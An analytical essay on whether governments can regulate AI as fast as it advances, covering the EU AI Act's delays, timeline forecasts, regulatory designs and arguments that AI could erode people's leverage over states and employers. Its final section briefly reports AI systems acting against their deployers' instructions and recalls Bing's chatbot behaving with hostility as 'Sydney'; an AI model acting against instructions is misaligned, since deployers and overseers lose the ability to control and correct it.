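The EU's AI Act faced both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission wrote its proposal nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suits software that ranks job applicants better than a chatbot with many uses. The Council and the Parliament had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The EU then fell behind schedule on the duties it had understood from the start.

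A lack of technical standards caused part of the delay. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law, so many companies wanted to see them first. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026.

The Council approved the postponement at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), about five weeks before the duties were due to start. For hiring software and similar uses, the postponement lasts sixteen months, or about 4.4 doublings of METR's time horizon. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it only gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which the delay doesn't change.

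The same amendment shows that the EU can move faster on a narrow problem. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real people. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment expanded the restrictions on such deepfakes and on AI-made images of child abuse. The new bans took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the images flooded X. The harm was easy to see, few companies wanted to defend it, and legislators were already considering a suitable bill.

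### Do people adopt AI as fast as it improves?

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slow lawmaking can still keep up if society also changes slowly. They expected AI's transformative effects to take decades, because invention, product development and adoption each have speed limits. Factory electrification was similarly slow. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, roughly forty years after the first power stations.

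People took up AI much faster than factories took up electricity. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20% at a comparable point. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of these people used AI rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That is a good answer about productivity in 2024, but the figures are now more than two years old.

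How quickly AI's effects arrive depends partly on how many people have to agree to its use. A hospital needs approval from regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it can use AI to diagnose patients, while a pupil can use it to do her homework without anyone's approval. New York's schools restricted AI nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, and by then a whole cohort of pupils had used it at home. Jotwell's reviewer similarly notes that the argument for slow diffusion does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

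AI research is another exception, and probably the most important one. The companies that build the models also use them, so they can adopt new ones without waiting for customers or regulators. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that this adoption already matters. Elsewhere, a slow start is weak evidence that later effects will also be slow, because change could come suddenly once AI can do the work that now holds it back. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

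By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had moved somewhat closer to their critics' views. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect people and organisations to limit the speed of social change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

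They think slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they don't want to keep every obstacle. They want to know, for instance, whether computer simulations could replace some testing if clinical trials delay new drugs. Reforms like this would bring AI's benefits sooner, but would also take away some of the time that slow institutions give everyone else to prepare.

### If the short forecasts are right

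The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the forecast is right, employers may be deciding whether to hire office workers at all when the EU's duties for hiring software start in December 2027.

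METR's visit to Anthropic was the forecasters' main reason. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the rise to 1.9 times the old rate. If that is right, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times, since 80% of 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Before the visit, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave that less than a 4% chance by November. Their simple extrapolations now give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

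The forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the group's dates. The large shift in November therefore depends heavily on one mostly redacted study by METR. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%.

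Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, he finds that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would take about eighteen months to close. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened more slowly than the benchmarks implied. His figures are a good reason to doubt the exact dates but a weaker reason to plan on having decades, since AI is still improving at real research work in his own data.

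Governments can prepare for short timelines before this dispute is settled. A government that prepares for 2028 will have spent some money early if the change comes in 2040. If it instead prepares for 2040 and the change comes in 2028, firms may have reorganised before its laws take effect. This favours early rules that a government can easily undo, but it is a poor argument for a permanent ban that might keep out useful products for decades.

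### Rules about outcomes

Legislators can avoid writing new rules for each AI model by regulating how AI affects people. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal applied the ordinary law on careless false statements, so no chatbot law was needed, and the same rule will cover whatever system the airline uses next.

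New York City tried something similar for hiring. Since July 2023, employers who use automated tools to choose staff have had to publish audits comparing how often the tools select people of different sexes and races. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024, they found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the city largely let employers decide whether the law covered them. A rule about outcomes can stay up to date as the technology changes, but it can still fail if nobody collects the information needed to apply it.

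Such rules also usually apply after the harm is done, and someone has to show who caused it. That was easy for a man with a plane ticket, but it would be very hard for a graduate who never got an interview because firms in her field had stopped hiring beginners.

### Powers that start at a threshold

A legislature can also agree on a response in advance and let a measurement trigger it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and gives that developer extra duties. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets the threshold at 10^26 and directs a state agency to recommend updated definitions each year. A 2023 order by President Biden set a reporting threshold at the same level, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

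Computing power is easy to define but a poor measure of what a model can do, let alone of its effects on society. Companies have tried thresholds based more directly on dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on the day it released the model, because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons that could cause mass casualties. The company could act that fast because it had written the rule and built the safeguards beforehand, but it can also change the rule at any time.

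For jobs, unemployment is a more relevant trigger. Since 1970, American law has automatically lengthened unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Congress has still had to pass emergency extensions in major recessions, partly because the automatic ones started late or ended early. A trigger for AI job losses could also respond too late. If firms stop hiring beginners instead of dismissing staff, overall unemployment may stay low for years while young people struggle to find work, so a good trigger would also track unemployment among recent graduates.

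### Temporary rules

An expiry date makes it less risky to adopt a rule before the evidence is complete, because a mistaken rule ends unless somebody renews it. In 2024, Utah passed an AI law, set to expire after about a year, that required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. In 2025, legislators narrowed that requirement and extended the law to July 2027. Collingridge would probably have approved, but one renewal in one small state is weak evidence for the approach.

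China moved even faster. Its regulators published draft interim rules on public chatbots in April 2023, softened several requirements after companies objected, and put the final version into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. They could move this fast largely because they didn't need a parliament's agreement.

Union contracts are also temporary rules, and Hollywood actors used their 2026 renewal to tighten the terms on synthetic characters. But the new contract lasts four years, about thirteen doublings at METR's rate. A contract could instead let either side reopen the AI clauses every year. The risk of frequent renewal is that whichever side has grown stronger since the last round can rewrite the terms.

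The EU plans to use sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. These should help officials learn about a system before many people depend on it. But member states now have until August 2027 to open one, a year later than the original law required.

### Preparing before a capability becomes cheap

New abilities usually appear first in a few expensive models, which gives everyone else some warning. Suppose the first AI system that can do all of a bookkeeper's work costs $200 an hour, and a bookkeeper earns $25. If the system's price falls thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the price of reaching a given benchmark score, it will be cheaper than the bookkeeper in about ten months. That is enough time for a government to set up payments for people who lose their jobs, but not for a bookkeeper to retrain as a nurse.

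The best-known attempt to use such a lag is in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave selected companies and maintainers of important software early access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. This suits software because a company can release a fix in days. It would help much less with a network for detecting new biological viruses that takes six years to build, especially when the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. Governments have to start such slow work based on a forecast, before the capability exists.

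### Regulators who use AI

If AI speeds up companies, it could speed up regulators too. Britain's government built a tool called Consult to sort the public's comments on proposed policies. In a 2025 Scottish trial with more than 2,000 responses, it found nearly the same themes as officials. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and hoped to go from an idea to a finished draft in 30 days. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant in June 2025, but some told CNN that summer that it had invented studies.

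Drafting and sorting are only a small part of the delay. Suppose a two-year law needs three months of drafting, three of consultation, twelve of negotiation and six for companies to prepare. If AI removed all of the drafting and two months of the consultation, the law would still take nineteen months. The models' time horizon would grow about 39-fold in that time, instead of a hundredfold over the full two years. Twelve of the nineteen months would go on negotiation between people with different interests, who have no more reason to compromise when the draft is written faster.

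AI may help more with gathering evidence. A labour ministry could use it to read job advertisements and payroll records every week and notice a fall in hiring long before an academic study came out. Officials would still have to decide what to measure and whether AI had caused the fall.

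## Does AI weaken the people who would do the steering?

In 1960 the Pacific dockworkers won their deal because employers needed them to move cargo. They had leverage, the power to win concessions because others need one's work, votes, taxes or consent. If AI removes that need, people may have enough time to steer and still be too weak to do it. The argument has four steps:

1. People won most earlier concessions because somebody powerful needed their work, their taxes or their military service.
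2. AI may come to do the work, produce the taxable income and do much of the fighting.
3. Those who control the AI then have less reason to concede anything.
4. New rules become harder to win, and old ones become easier to repeal.

The first step fits dockworkers better than it fits the children in British cotton mills, who eventually got protection without any leverage of their own. So losing leverage may delay and reduce concessions without ending them.

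### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. People control institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, trained and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than voting does, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

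Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies mostly make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, companies will cater to whoever has the money. In a mild version, people grow richer through shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In a severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

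The mild version requires only that most people lose their wages and own little. Besides job losses, the severe version requires continued demand for all those data centres, either from a few owners who keep paying for them or from AI systems that spend money no person supervises.

Culture is the least developed part of the case. In the past, ideologies that ruined their followers eventually ran out of people to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit will disappear if AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read. They give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and behaved erratically, sometimes with hostility. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was slight,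 and the episode is weak evidence that AI could take over a culture. But voters who get their news and advice from a few AI systems may find it harder to agree on what to demand.

The state depends on people for force as well as taxes. Soldiers and police who come from the public may refuse orders or let others overthrow the government, which limits how badly it can treat people. Autonomous drones could remove that limit because they have no ties to the public. Courts could also become less useful if AI drafts and interprets laws so complicated that citizens need AI to use them.

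A remedy in one area can cause problems in another. A public fund that pays people out of AI profits makes them dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues still favour taxing AI revenue, along with human approval of critical decisions, better statistics on how much of the economy AI runs, and AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs a company, the more reason the company has to evade it. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

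### Living off AI as some states live off oil

In 2025, Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, who answered the Mechanize founders, published a narrower version of this argument, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for one.

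Drago and Laine compare AI with oil, which also brings in a lot of money, needs few workers and usually has few owners. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see it as a warning if taxes on AI companies and their customers reached similar shares.

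Oil income leaves rulers a good deal of choice. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries are autocracies that earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

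Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot plots early and use drones to defeat an uprising. They see two better ways out. One is Norway's, where strong democratic institutions controlled the oil money from the start. The other is an economy in which people remain useful, and they want developers to build technology for that purpose. The second plan has the same weakness as all attempts to favour AI that assists workers, because a better model may replace the people an earlier one helped.

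### What oil did to democracy

Ross's review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. The main sceptics, Haber and Menaldo, had found no general resource curse in data going back to 1800 (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011).

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the sceptics' data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Few countries produced much oil before the 1940s, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

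The timing suggests that resource income helps keep autocrats in power once the government controls it, which matters for AI because AI income currently goes to companies. A government that took half of their stock would become more like an oil state, though less so if the law made it pay the proceeds directly to citizens. If the companies kept the money, they might gain power over the government instead, and research on oil states is a poor guide to that.

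Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, used data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 to test whether the effect depends on the kind of government a country already has. They estimated that for an autocracy as dependent on resources as Saudi Arabia, a lasting 10% rise in that dependence would cut the chance that it is a democracy ten years later by more than half, for example from 5% to about 2%. In countries that were already democratic, more dependence had no measurable effect on whether democracy survived.

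They explain the difference through taxes. A ruler who needs money from people who can hide it or move it abroad has to offer them something in return, such as a parliament that can hold him to his promises. Oil money removes the need for this bargain. But a parliament that already exists when the oil money arrives can control how the government spends it.

This result is encouraging for today's democracies, but it is weak evidence about a democracy that gets most of its income from a resource, which is the case Drago and Laine worry about. The most resource-dependent countries in the study were all autocracies, and in Norway resource income averaged less than a tenth of GDP.

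*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) also found that earlier institutions matter. It compared 12 countries, before and after their oil discoveries peaked, with weighted mixes of similar countries. The 12 ended up with democracy scores 8% lower on average, but India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) has better evidence of cause and effect. Brazil shares out offshore oil royalties by a formula based on geography, population and oil prices, which local politicians can't influence. Bhavnani and colleagues checked whether mayors in 939 municipalities were more likely to win re-election between 2000 and 2012 if they received more royalties. A rise of one standard deviation in royalties increased a mayor's chance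 of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points in municipalities that had collected little tax before the windfall, but had no clear effect in those that had collected a lot.

Mayors in the weaker municipalities seem to have spent the money on public jobs, administration and their own campaigns. Tax collection is only a rough measure of the quality of a municipality's institutions, but the study suggests that easy money can weaken political competition in a country that remains a democracy. That effect would not show up in a count of fallen democracies.

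The research on oil supports Drago and Laine's fears about autocracies much better than their fears about established democracies. But it tests only part of their argument, because oil can replace taxes, yet every oil state has still needed soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace those workers too.

### Why elites gave up their monopoly on the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution led rich elites in the 19th century to give the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. An elite could try to buy off the poor with money instead, but the threat of revolution comes and goes, and the elite can stop paying once it has passed. The vote makes the payments last, because the poor majority can then set the taxes.

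Suppose a revolution would be worth £6 a year to a poor family, after accounting for the destruction. The elite offers £10 in any year when a revolution is possible and nothing in other years. If revolution is possible in one year out of ten, the offer averages £1 a year, so the family does better by revolting. The elite can prevent this only by granting the vote, which brings the family £10 every year. If revolution is possible in eight years out of ten, the offer averages £8 a year, and the family accepts it without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

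In Britain, the prime minister Earl Grey said of the first Reform Act, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." A year after riots in London's Hyde Park, the Reform Act of 1867 raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, although the First World War caused part of the increase.

This history supports the claim that people won concessions because they had leverage, but their leverage was the ability to revolt. AI could take away people's wages years before any government can do without human soldiers and police, so people may lose their power over employers well before their power over the state. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that other causes contributed, including changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class. They think these mattered especially for women's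 right to vote, which would mean that people can sometimes win rights without threatening anyone.

The vote was worth having because it outlasted the threat that produced it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take it away, arguing that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties. Yet their own account includes France, which gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. AI could make excluding people much easier if the main obstacle is that they would strike and riot, but the vote should be safer if judges, officials and rival politicians defend the rules, at least while people, rather than AI, hold those posts.

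### What people keep when wages go

There are good reasons to doubt that people without jobs would be powerless, because losing a wage doesn't take away a person's vote, access to the courts or property rights. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies find it hard to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. A judge can order a ministry to pay a man who has never had a job, and a shareholder collects her dividends without working.

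The comparison with pensioners is limited, though, because pensioners have working children, and younger workers defend pensions that they expect to draw themselves. If hardly anyone worked, people would have to rely much more on their votes. Property protects only those who own some, and even large owners can lose influence in a fast-changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

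In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine grant that institutions resist change, but expect incentives to overcome this resistance in the long run because states have to keep up with their rivals. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have good weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. But these changes took centuries, and the institutions people want to protect from AI may only have to hold for decades while people work out something better.

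Another reply is that people can lock in the rules while they still have leverage. That depends on acting early and getting the details right. Alaska's politicians could cut the oil dividend because the constitution didn't protect it. Shares in each citizen's own name, with a right to sue if the state takes them, would be harder to remove than a line in the budget. Similarly, a law that only human officers may use force against a crowd is easier to pass while the police are still human.

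Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out how people and institutions respond. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which people react to a loss by trying to stop it. Jedlička expects people to organise, some to defend AI because their incomes depend on it and others to fight it because they have lost their incomes. He also expects the loss of power to vary between countries, because the European Union, with its stronger job protection and social security, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

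He adds that many of the workers AI threatens, such as the Hollywood writers, are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden political break that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, possibly long before it exists. If he is right, the backlash could come while strikes still hurt employers.

Jedlička argues persuasively that people are unlikely to lose their influence without a fight, but they might not win. The government crushed the Luddites, and he concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever put it down and that some futures may still end in disempowerment. His reply is therefore strongest for the years just ahead. National differences should last longer, though competition between states may erode them.

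### Leverage in late 2026

Most people still have the leverage they would lose if this argument is right. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), so employers still need workers. The federal government does too, because it still gets most of its revenue from taxes on labour.

But that figure could miss the start of a decline. Drago and Laine predict in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then dismiss people level by level, from the bottom up. If AI is causing the weak hiring of young Americans, it fits the start of that pattern. People who have never been hired can't strike, and most of them don't belong to a union that could bargain for them.

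Control of advanced AI is already concentrated. According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research. Such companies can afford to lobby against any rule they dislike. But a government has only a few companies to regulate, and in the summer of 2026 the US government showed that it could hold back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Voters can still influence how it uses that power.

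### Whether AI systems follow instructions

Steering also assumes that AI systems do what the people deploying them intend. The tutoring rules in the Turkish school prevented harm because the chatbot generally followed them. If a bank tells its system to ignore applicants' religion and the system uses it anyway, the bank breaks the law without meaning to. A fine then helps only if the bank can correct the system. In 2026, AI companies reported cases where their systems acted against instructions.

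More obedient AI would make rules easier to apply, but it wouldn't restore anyone's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly as its owner asked. In military AI, obedience is part of the danger, because a government has less to fear from an army that can't refuse orders. Legislators could require military AI to reject unlawful orders, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters. This would work only if developers made the refusal reliable and legislators passed the law while the government still needed human soldiers.
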